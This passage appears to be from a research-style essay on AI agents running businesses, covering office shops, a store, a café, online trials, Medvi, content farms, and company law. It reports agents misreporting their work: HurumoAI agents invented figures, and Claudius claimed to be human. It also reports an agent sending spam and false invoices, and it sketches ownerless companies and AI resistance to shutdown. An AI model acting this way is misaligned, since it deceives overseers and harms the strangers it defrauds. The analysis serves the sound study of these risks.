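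In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs filled the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told this.

Claudius lost money, mostly because it was too accommodating to customers. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in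 mind. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also insisted for a night that it was human, and promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, newer models took over, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. It's hard to say how much the better models contributed, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions. The shop's software now showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and the agent could collect payment before placing an order. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. A simple program could enforce some of these ordinary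 precautions without AI.

Supervision by another agent helped less. Anthropic appointed an agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. It also got a simple subtraction wrong by more than $60 in a message to Claudius. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's supervision.

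Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent hadn't improved. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

People still checked every purchase, delivered the goods and stopped bad deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

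Anthropic's description of the profits covers prices and discounts but not the cost of inference, which could make a large difference to such a small business. Cash's message implies a sales target of about $197 a day. If the shop met that target and kept half as gross profit, it would have about $98 a day before paying for the agent. With an agent as expensive as the average one in the 72-hour trial, the shop would lose about $35 a day, even if people stocked the fridge for free.

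### Andon Market

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

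The founders were right. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the account held slightly more than $60,000 and the shop had taken in about $20,000. The AI alone had cost about $20,000, or roughly $131 a day. That is close to the $133 in the 72-hour trial, but probably by coincidence, since a shop and a three-day website have little in common. A reporter who visited the shop found revenue "lagging far behind" the AI bill, so sales may not have covered even the cost of the AI.

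The full loss is almost certainly larger than the fall in the bank balance. If the revenue went into the account, about $60,000 has left it. Rent is $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. After rent and $20,000 for inference, about $2,500 would remain for stock and the pay of at least two full-time workers. That's far too little, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from outside the account.

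Some of Luna's decisions would have hurt any shop. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the normal price was $25. Customers had to buy from Luna by telephone, even with a human clerk standing next to them. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops.

But the shop's losses are weak evidence about what an owner who cared about profit could achieve with the same model, because the shop isn't a determined attempt to make money. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) quotes the shop's lead employee as saying, "We're not pushing sales." The founders say they want to find out what AI can and can't do, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

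It is also unclear how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of which need no human approval. But the visiting reporter thought people had to approve everything, and a clerk said in another interview that it was almost as if he ran the shop while an AI kept a checklist.

Luna had considerable human help with its best-known decision, to fire an employee. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. LobsterBlog, citing *Time*, adds that Luna had first suggested only a formal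 warning, and changed its recommendation after a manager made the preferred answer clear.

Luna was too lenient with its other employees. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Employees were also the people it harmed most. It posted one worker's salary where colleagues could see it, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna had overlooked employment law.

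Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs welcomes the kindness but says that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. Many of those tests were simulations such as Vending-Bench. If the same is true of real shops, an owner who wants a profit has a reason to replace Luna with a more ruthless model.

### A café and a start-up

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona set up the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. In about a month, Mona spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

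Some of that spending was the normal cost of opening a café. But Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few workers, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. On some days it forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona forgets its past orders once they no longer fit in its working memory. The café was still struggling to make a profit in August, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

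Journalist Evan Ratliff ran a start-up, HurumoAI, with an AI co-chief executive and several AI employees, who were supposed to develop an app. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that HurumoAI had some users but no revenue by May 2026. Ratliff estimated that the agents invented 10% of what they told him. One reported a 40% rise in the app's performance when no development had taken place. A human boss who doesn't check such reports may not realise that the company is failing.

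### Harm before profit

The main trials differ so much that a direct ranking would be misleading, but the combination of revenue and harm is informative.

| Trial | Starting resources | Length | Human help | Revenue | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350 and an existing app | 24 hours | Set-up, and a forum post by a stranger | No new revenue | Unwanted emails and misleading user numbers |
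| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each | 72 hours, less for two agents | Set-up, and an early stop for two agents | None from customers | 2,797 unwanted emails and $12,431 of false invoices |
| Project Vend, phase one | A small office shop | About a month | Restocking and supplies | Some, but the shop lost money | Wrong payment details |
| Project Vend, phase two | Office shops in three cities | Several months | Checks on purchases, restocking and help with bad deals | Enough for mostly profitable weeks | Little, though staff had to stop an illegal contract |
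| Andon Market | $100,000 | Five months so far | Shop staff, monitoring and legal corrections | About $20,000, at a loss | Little to customers, more to employees |
| Stockholm café | $21,000 | First month | Baristas and support from Andon Labs | $5,700, at a loss | None reported |

The agents that did the most harm to strangers earned nothing from them. An agent can therefore become a nuisance before it is good at business, as long as somebody else pays for its computing. This means the divergence condition can start to hold before the earning condition does. However, these trials, like the simulations, don't show that misconduct is profitable.

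The shops did much less harm to the public than the online agents did, perhaps because the shops' customers came to them. The online agents began with no customers, and almost all of their misconduct happened while they were trying to reach some. The shops may also have done less harm because they mostly used Claude models, had people watching, and faced no deadline after which nothing mattered. No trial has tested these factors separately.

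Each model in the 72-hour trial had only one run, which is too few to rank them. Even the complete lack of revenue is less conclusive than it looks. If each agent had a 35% chance of making at least one sale, the chance that all seven would fail is

$$0.65^7 \approx 0.05$$

so a success rate of up to about a third would be just about compatible with the result. This treats the seven models as equally capable, which they probably aren't.

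The trial had no human comparison either. A person with $300, a new email address and no reputation might also earn nothing in 72 hours. Giving seven people the same task would be cheap and would show how much they earned and how many resorted to spam.

The agents might have been more successful and behaved better over a longer period. New businesses often take months to find customers, and a 72-hour deadline leaves an agent no time to benefit from being honest. On the other hand, Bottleneck Labs was watching and cancelled the invoices. An inattentive owner might have let Quinn continue.

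### Whether weak businesses simply close

These failures may not matter much, because businesses that lose money close. An owner who ran 1,000 agents like those in the 72-hour trial would spend about $133,000 a day on inference and get nothing back. Bottleneck Labs plans to run its future experiments only in simulations, according to etailment.

This is a strong objection to the ownerless version of the claim, since none of the online agents came close to supporting itself.

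This objection is weaker against the volume version, because new owners can replace those who give up. Suppose that 1,000 people a day each start an agent, lose about $400 and close it after three days. About 3,000 agents would be running at any time, and at the rate in the trial they would send about 400,000 emails a day. People would keep receiving these emails even though every business failed. Fewer people might start agents as word of the losses spread, though cheaper computing would make each loss smaller.

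Some owners also have reasons to keep a failing business open. Entrepreneur reports that Andon Labs plans to run its shop for the full three-year lease despite the losses, because it wants the information. In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses, so that other people can hand their companies over to agents. Investors sometimes fund unprofitable start-ups for years, hoping for later growth, and they could do the same for AI-run ones.

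Businesses close when they lose money, whether or not they do harm. If an honest CodeProbe sells nothing while a dishonest one gets two payments from every fifty invoices, the honest one closes first. Cheaper inference would make this worse, because at $1 a day, one $49 invoice paid by mistake would cover the agent's computing for seven weeks.

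## What is observed of AI in online business today

Outside of experiments, businesses that rely heavily on AI differ in how much the AI decides. In most of the well-documented ones, a person makes the decisions and uses AI as a tool for writing, drawing or answering customers. In some, agents carry out whole jobs while people check the results. Businesses that an agent runs alone are harder to find, and those that publish their accounts have earned very little.

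### Two employees and $401 million

The best-known small company built on AI is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. The *New York Times* profiled it in April 2026, and The Star reprinted the article as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026). Matthew Gallagher started the business in September 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which he used to write the software and website, make advertisements and answer customers. His only employee was his brother. Medvi took in $401 million in 2025 and made $65 million in profit.

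Hims & Hers, an established rival, has 2,442 employees and annual revenue of $2.4 billion, or about $1 million per employee. Medvi's revenue per employee is about $200 million, but the comparison overstates AI's contribution because two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Gallagher also uses contract engineers, advertising agencies, a law firm and an accounting firm. The Star ranks platform fees first among Medvi's costs, followed by marketing and then software, so much of the $336 million it spent probably went to companies with ordinary staff.

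At Medvi, AI mainly took over the work of a marketing department and some of the customer service. But the chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and it passed more than 1,000 callers to his mobile phone. Medvi therefore uses AI as a tool, and a person makes the important decisions.

The *Times* saw Medvi's accounts, which is better evidence than a founder's word but weaker than a published audit. Marcus, in *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company”*, quotes a friend who doubts the revenue and asks why it would be "the only thing they're telling the truth about". The figures are at least consistent with each other. Revenue of $401 million from 250,000 customers is about $1,600 each, which would buy a plausible four to six months of treatment at the prices that ConsumerAffairs' *MEDVi Reviews* gives for the company's own-brand injections. The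 projected $1.8 billion for 2026 is less well supported, because Gallagher described sales of more than $3 million a day, and $3 million a day comes to only about $1.1 billion a year.

### Invented doctors

Much of the criticism of Medvi concerns its marketing, where it relied most on AI. In *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, Dupré traced the website's before-and-after photographs to their sources. "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi's help, was a Reddit user who had lost weight years earlier by giving up alcohol. Someone had apparently used AI to change his face. A doctor Medvi named as a partner told Dupré he was not involved with the company.

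Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many in the names of apparently fictitious doctors, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of the advertising came through affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission, and that the company works to take down undisclosed AI doctors. After Business Insider raised this with him, active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

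In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter addressed to Medvi, objecting that a Medvi-branded website falsely implied that the company made its own drugs and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. Medvi replied that it had never received an FDA letter and that the site belonged to an affiliate. Futurism found that Medvi's main website had displayed the same kind of misleading bottle pictures during the FDA's review, which an affiliate running the other site would not explain.

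Customers disagree sharply about the company. Nearly 90% of its roughly 2,200 ConsumerAffairs ratings are at the top or bottom of the scale. Satisfied customers describe losing weight and dealing with helpful staff. Others report charges after they had cancelled, including one who counted four payments of $399 without receiving any medicine. People with strong feelings are more likely to leave reviews, so we can't infer from these ratings how often customers have such problems. We also can't tell from them whether a person or software refused the refunds.

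### More companies, for several possible reasons

If AI makes it easier to start a business, more people should be starting them. Inc. Russia, citing figures from the investment company Apollo that the *Financial Times* analysed, reports that Americans filed an average of fewer than 80,000 applications a week to register businesses in the 15 years to 2019. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the weekly number has almost always been above 100,000.

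This comparison leaves out 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic pushed applications up sharply before ChatGPT existed. Some of the later businesses surely use AI, but the totals also include people who began working for themselves for other reasons, and the two groups can't be separated. Applications also don't measure how many businesses are trading. One person can register ten companies that never sell anything, and an agent selling planners through its owner's existing account adds nothing to the total.

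The number of new British companies in application software rose by 40% in the first half of 2026, to 28,100. AI is a likely cause, because it has made software much cheaper to write. But the figures don't distinguish companies in which agents do most of the work from those that sell an AI product but have an ordinary staff.

Inc. Russia also describes a business with more independent agents. Two entrepreneurs in Helsinki have an agent coordinating the construction of a laboratory worth about $500,000, including buying equipment and dealing with contractors. Other agents run simple experiments under human supervision. According to the article, entrepreneurs who use agents still have to check the agents' work, correct mistakes and set new tasks, and some now have more decisions to make than before.

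### Websites that hardly anyone edits

Some owners supervise their AI much less closely. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March. These websites publish large amounts of AI-written news without clearly saying so, and they look like the work of human journalists. Software from Pangram Labs flags likely AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts check the result.

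A typical content farm earns money from advertisements that automated systems place on its pages. In October 2025, one published a false story that Coca-Cola, which wasn't a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. The story carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. NewsGuard had previously found up to 141 major brands advertising on such sites over two months. The advertisers probably didn't know where their advertisements appeared, since they buy space across thousands of sites at once.

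iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported NewsGuard's first count of 49 sites in 2023. The rise to 3,006 is enormous, but some of it may come from better detection. NewsGuard says that the number more than doubled over the past year, which requires an average of at least 125 new sites a month, and that it is now growing by 300 to 500 a month. The launch of the new detection system could account for part of that acceleration. NewsGuard also sells this data to advertisers, so it benefits from public concern about the problem. On the other hand, it can count only the sites it finds, and the total leaves out AI-made books and videos altogether.

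NewsGuard links 358 of the sites, about 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation, so not all of them exist to make money. It does not estimate what the rest earn. Their spread suggests that many owners expect a profit, but a site may cost so little that people start one with only a slim hope of profit.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, describes AI-generated news outlets that operate "with little to no human oversight". These outlets are closer to AI-run businesses than Medvi is, although a person may still choose the topics and the advertising company. Readers can't tell from the page whether a person does, but it makes little difference to the harm, because a false story misleads them either way.

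Social media platforms reward similar behaviour when they pay popular accounts. During the 2026 World Cup, fact-checkers found many unlabelled AI images of sexualised female football fans. EU DisinfoLab reports that the fact-checkers considered the platforms' payment schemes the main cause. Many of the accounts posting the images also directed viewers to paid sites such as OnlyFans.

### Scam advertisements and unwanted email

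Income from scams is much harder to estimate because scammers don't publish accounts. Buntz cites a Reuters report that Meta projected earning a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's revenue that year was about $164 billion, so a tenth would be roughly $16 billion.

The $16 billion is an internal projection of what Meta earns. The advertisers presumably took in more than they paid, or they would have stopped. The figure also includes scams that use no AI and real products that Meta's rules forbid. In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta about weight-loss advertisements with AI-generated before-and-after pictures. Their letter is good evidence that sellers use AI this way, but it doesn't show how much of the $16 billion depends on AI.

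There are also few reliable figures on spam, but a lawsuit against Medvi gives some idea of the scale one business can reach. In March 2026, a customer accused the company of benefiting from unsolicited emails that affiliates sent to promote its drugs. The customer seeks damages of $1,000 per email under California law for a group of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's profit for 2025. These are allegations, and affiliates could have sent the same emails without AI.

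### What agents earn when left alone

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person opened the accounts, supplied a prepaid card and then left Tally to run the business. Tally works in a few scheduled sessions a day and chooses its own product, prices and marketing. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human.

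By the end of the second day, Tally had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needs 257 sales to reach the target. If one visitor in fifty bought a copy, it would need about 220 visitors a day for the remaining 58 days. Two days are too few to judge a business, but Tally also found another AI-run business that sells similar products and still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

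Both figures come from the businesses themselves. They are more believable than claims of a large income would be, because reporting zero income does not help to sell a guide to making money with agents. Anyone who sells courses, software or tokens connected with an agent has a reason to exaggerate its earnings.

Agents that trade cryptocurrency could offer better proof, since anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public ledger. But the ledger doesn't show whether the agent or its owner chose the trades. The money may also have come from admirers or the owner rather than from trading. If the wallet holds a token that few people trade, the agent might not be able to sell it for anything near the quoted price. A convincing account would have to show sales to unconnected customers, every cost including inference, and a record of each human decision. Qu and colleagues concluded in April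 that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that still looks right.

### Agents that bargain for people

AI agents may also affect trade by buying and selling on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who had belongings to sell and $100 each to spend. An AI interviewer talked to each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted. The employees' agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over a week, without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

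Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, but only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and did not know which model they had.

The stronger agents got better terms. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus sold a given item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, each roughly 12–13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

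The people with weaker agents mostly didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. The other evidence is less clear. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. A sample that small could easily miss a real preference for Opus. However, these people had seen the results of all four markets before ranking them, while a real seller would see only the $38.

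The participants were colleagues trading unwanted possessions, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. A company bargaining with strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. If a million customers each paid $2.45 too much because the company had the better agent, the company would gain $2.45 million, and few of the customers would know they had overpaid.

### How small costs add up

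The company gained the $2.45 million that its customers lost. Spam is worse in this respect because its recipients lose far more than the sender gains.

Suppose a planner shop sends a million emails at a total cost of $100. Twenty people buy a $6 planner, so the shop takes in $120 and makes $20. Each recipient spends three seconds on the message. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the total cost to them is

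$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{3{,}600} \times \$20 \approx \$16{,}700$$

which is more than 800 times what the shop gained. Each recipient loses less than two cents, so none has much reason to complain. The agents in the 72-hour trial spent far too much on inference to send email this cheaply, but a sender who writes one message and copies it a million times has almost no inference cost.

The larger loss comes when people stop reading email from strangers. A furniture maker might get one genuine enquiry a week from a stranger, worth $5 to her on average. Checking 300 junk messages a week, at three seconds each, also costs her $5 of time. If she gets more junk than that, she is better off ignoring all email from strangers. She loses little by doing so at that point, but an honest customer who wants a table now gets no reply, and her competitors may stop reading their messages for the same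 reason.

This can last after the spam subsides. If junk falls to 100 messages a week, reading her messages would be worthwhile again, but she won't find out because she has stopped looking. Many people already ignore calls from unknown numbers similarly.

A spam filter that catches 90% of junk lets the furniture maker cope with 3,000 messages a week instead of 300, though it will probably discard some real enquiries too. Cheaper AI helps both spammers and filters, since it can write more varied spam and also recognise it. Whether people abandon a channel depends on which improves faster, the spam or the filters.

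### Old misconduct at a lower price

Fake doctors, invented reviews and subscriptions that are hard to cancel all existed before AI. One view is that AI has made such misconduct cheaper, and that society can deal with it in familiar ways.

Much in Medvi's own industry supports that argument. The FTC, the consumer regulator, accused another weight-loss company, NextMed, of posting fake positive reviews and using before-and-after photographs of people who weren't its clients. According to PBS, the FDA objected to Hims & Hers' marketing in September 2025 on much the same grounds as it later objected to Medvi's. Moon, Alkire and Close list nearly 30 telehealth companies, including Medvi, that received FDA warnings in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 letters in June.

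Hims & Hers also faces complaints about billing. Goodwin Procter's *FTC And Seven States File Amended Complaint Against Telehealth Provider* (2026) describes allegations that the company enrolled people in subscriptions without clear warning and made the subscriptions hard to cancel. Medvi's unhappy customers report similar problems, though Hims & Hers has more than a thousand times as many employees. The evidence so far suggests that Medvi copied the industry's worst practices with fewer people.

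But making misconduct cheaper can change who suffers from it. Suppose a fraudster needs four hours of conversation to win a victim's trust, and values that time at $15 an hour. Cheating anyone out of less than $60 isn't worth the time. If an agent could hold the same conversation for $2, cheating people out of $40 would become profitable. The same trick would then reach people whom fraudsters used to leave alone because of the labour cost. This effect is enough for the volume version of the claim if the total harm becomes large enough.

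Neither Medvi's case nor Quinn's shows a difference in kind, which would require evidence that agents cause profitable harm their owners neither asked for nor knew about. Gallagher publicly defended Medvi's pictures of invented doctors, comparing them to the stock photographs that advertisers have always used. Quinn's false invoices came closer, since Bottleneck Labs hadn't suggested them, but there is no sign that anyone paid them.

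A marketplace could provide better evidence by tracking shops before and after their owners handed them over to agents, and comparing them with similar shops that people continued to run. If refunds and complaints per thousand orders rose only in the shops that switched, the agents would be the likely cause. It would also matter if new offenders appeared faster than the marketplace could remove old ones, even with more staff and better software. Marketplaces already record refunds, complaints and closures, but they would still need a reliable way to tell which shops an agent runs.

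## Law, ownership and the means of stopping a harmful business

Every AI-run business in the trials had a human owner, a payment account and somebody who could switch it off. When Quinn's invoices drew complaints, Bottleneck Labs ended the run. The most serious objection to the threat model is that a process people can stop at any time is unlikely to ruin them. This objection assumes that the people who can stop it will notice the harm and want it to end.

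### From registration to closure

Suppose the planner shop starts to claim that doctors approve its allergy chart. The company registry could in theory have refused to register the shop, though an American can also sell under their own name without registering a company. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) examined what Delaware, the most popular state for large companies, requires of a new corporation. The state's files contain some addresses, the name of whoever submitted the papers and perhaps the name of an officer or director. None of these people has to know who owns the company. LoPucki filed a tax report for a corporation that had no directors, and Delaware still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

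Delaware has since tightened some of its rules. BillTrack50's *An Act To Amend Title 6 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) summarises a law that requires registered agents, the local firms that receive a company's legal papers, to verify the identity of their contacts. Government Technology reports that the state's secretary of state doubts an AI agent could start a limited liability company (LLC) on its own, because the process has "human touches". An LLC is a simple kind of company whose owners don't normally owe its debts.

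Opening a bank account is harder for an agent, because it has no passport. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the researcher J.C. Sharman asked 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries to set up a fictitious consulting business. Seventeen were willing to do so without independent proof of identity. One of the resulting companies, in Nevada, opened an online account with one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of Sharman's driving licence that showed an old address. Sharman published this in 2011. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify the people who own or control a company when it opens an account, but an operator can still pay somebody else to sign.

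Once the shop is trading, the marketplace and the payment processor know most about its refunds and complaints, and the processor can also freeze its money. Payment firms share a list of sellers they have dropped, so the same owner can't easily return under a new company name. In the earlier calculation, a dishonest shop was more profitable than an honest one as long as reopening cost less than $400. Reopening may well cost more than that if it requires another person willing to lend their name each time.

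Email and advertising platforms can cut the shop off from customers, but each sees only part of the business. In the 72-hour trial, two agents that reached their email limits sent invoices through Stripe instead. The company that supplies the AI model is better placed to stop the business, because all the agent's plans and drafts pass through its computers and it can close the account at once. It has no such control over an open model running on rented machines, but the hosting company could disconnect those machines if someone identified them.

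Courts and tax authorities usually act last. A court can order the shop to stop and seize its money, though little may be left by then. A tax authority can also take money from an account, but it has no particular reason to investigate a shop that pays tax on its dishonest income.

These controls look fairly strong against a single business with a known owner, but they work less well against large numbers of businesses. If 1,000 dishonest shops open every day and each lasts 30 days, 30,000 are trading at any time. Closing each shop after 15 days would halve that number, but if cheaper agents also doubled the number of shops opening each day, the total would stay at 30,000.

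### A company with no owner

Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a company doesn't need a human owner. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out a four-step method. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. The founder then adopts an operating agreement (the private contract that governs the company) that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. Next, the founder transfers the necessary equipment and intellectual property to the company, and finally resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no person inside it can overrule the software.

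Another lawyer, Matt Scherer, objects that courts would not accept this. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he thinks a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute, and that New York's law describes situations in which an LLC continues without members. Virginia's law mentions LLCs that have no members when they begin.

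If a court required an LLC to have members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other and then resign from both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no, which would make change impossible.

Bayern accepts that ordinary regulation would still apply to an AI-run company, that a state could seek to dissolve it, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes that make such companies possible. LoPucki agrees with him about the law but doubts that legislatures would act, because American states compete for company registrations and generally accept the registering state's rules about who may run a company. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, also conclude that one permissive state would be enough for an AI-run company to operate across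 the country.

LoPucki thinks four changes would be necessary. Governments would have to regulate the programming of advanced AI directly, ban software from controlling companies, make every company reveal its real owners, and trace international payments as they happen. He was pessimistic about all four, and cited an estimate that an ownership-disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress nevertheless passed such a law as part of the defence bill, and it took effect in January 2021. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his pessimism about disclosure proved largely right.

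LoPucki also expects ownerless companies to do best in crime, because software can't go to prison. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that corporations already behave much as he fears, and that governments seldom punish the people who run them. This makes ownerless companies less novel but no safer, since even a small fear of prison gives a manager a reason to hold back that software may lack.

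One weakness in LoPucki's argument is that the registering state's rules cover only a company's internal affairs. If the planner shop lies to parents in Ohio, Ohio can apply its consumer law to the shop no matter where the owner registered it. Also, an ownerless company would still need customers and a way to take payment.

Detecting that no human controls a company may be a bigger problem than legal theory. Bayern notes that an operator could give a false name for a member. Wyoming lets software manage one type of LLC. MIT Computational Law Report's *Human Control of Algorithmic Entities* asks how the officials who can dissolve such a company would learn that no human remained in control.

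### Bans on AI personhood, and Delaware's experiment

Several states have passed laws declaring that AI isn't a legal person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and by June five other states had bills pending. The article calls these laws premature because they close a question that research hasn't settled.

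The more immediate problem with AI-run businesses is that most of these laws don't cover Bayern's method, in which the legal person is the company and the software only controls it. Rules about who may hold company office address this more directly. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission describes a bill that would bar AI systems from being officers, directors or managers, and KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes another that would also bar AI from owning property. Even these rules might not stop an agent from running a company that is registered in a more permissive state or has a human director who approves whatever the agent suggests.

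Delaware is considering the opposite approach. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, announced a plan for a legal entity that an AI agent would manage, called an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC). John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

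An AIC would have a single member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it adequately funded. At first, AICs could operate only in a 30-month trial, with guardrails built into each one before it starts. Each AIC would have to tell its business partners that it is an autonomous entity. Arab 48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its status or ask a court to dissolve it.

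WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes law professor Christopher Bruner, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm these companies might do. The state wouldn't tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Still, an AIC with a named member, an activity log and a minimum amount of capital would be easier to stop than an ordinary LLC that an agent secretly runs, so dishonest operators would presumably choose the LLC.

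In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend a stricter rule under which a natural person controls every AI system, and owners register their systems and keep the systems' decisions readable by humans in court. They regard machine-only companies as a step towards rights that would leave people without power.

### Property rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein take nearly the opposite view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They are concerned with future systems that match human abilities and have goals people don't share. A developer will want to shut down or reprogram such a system, but preventing that will serve the system's goals, so each side has a reason to disable the other first.

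Suppose, for example, that peace is worth 3 to each side, open conflict is worth 1 to each, and a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and end up with 1, although both would prefer peace.

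The proposed remedy is to let AI systems make enforceable contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They could then trade with people, perhaps supplying a new medicine in return for computing power. If lasting trade raises each side's payoff from peace by 4, to 7, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side still does better to attack if the other is about to attack, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

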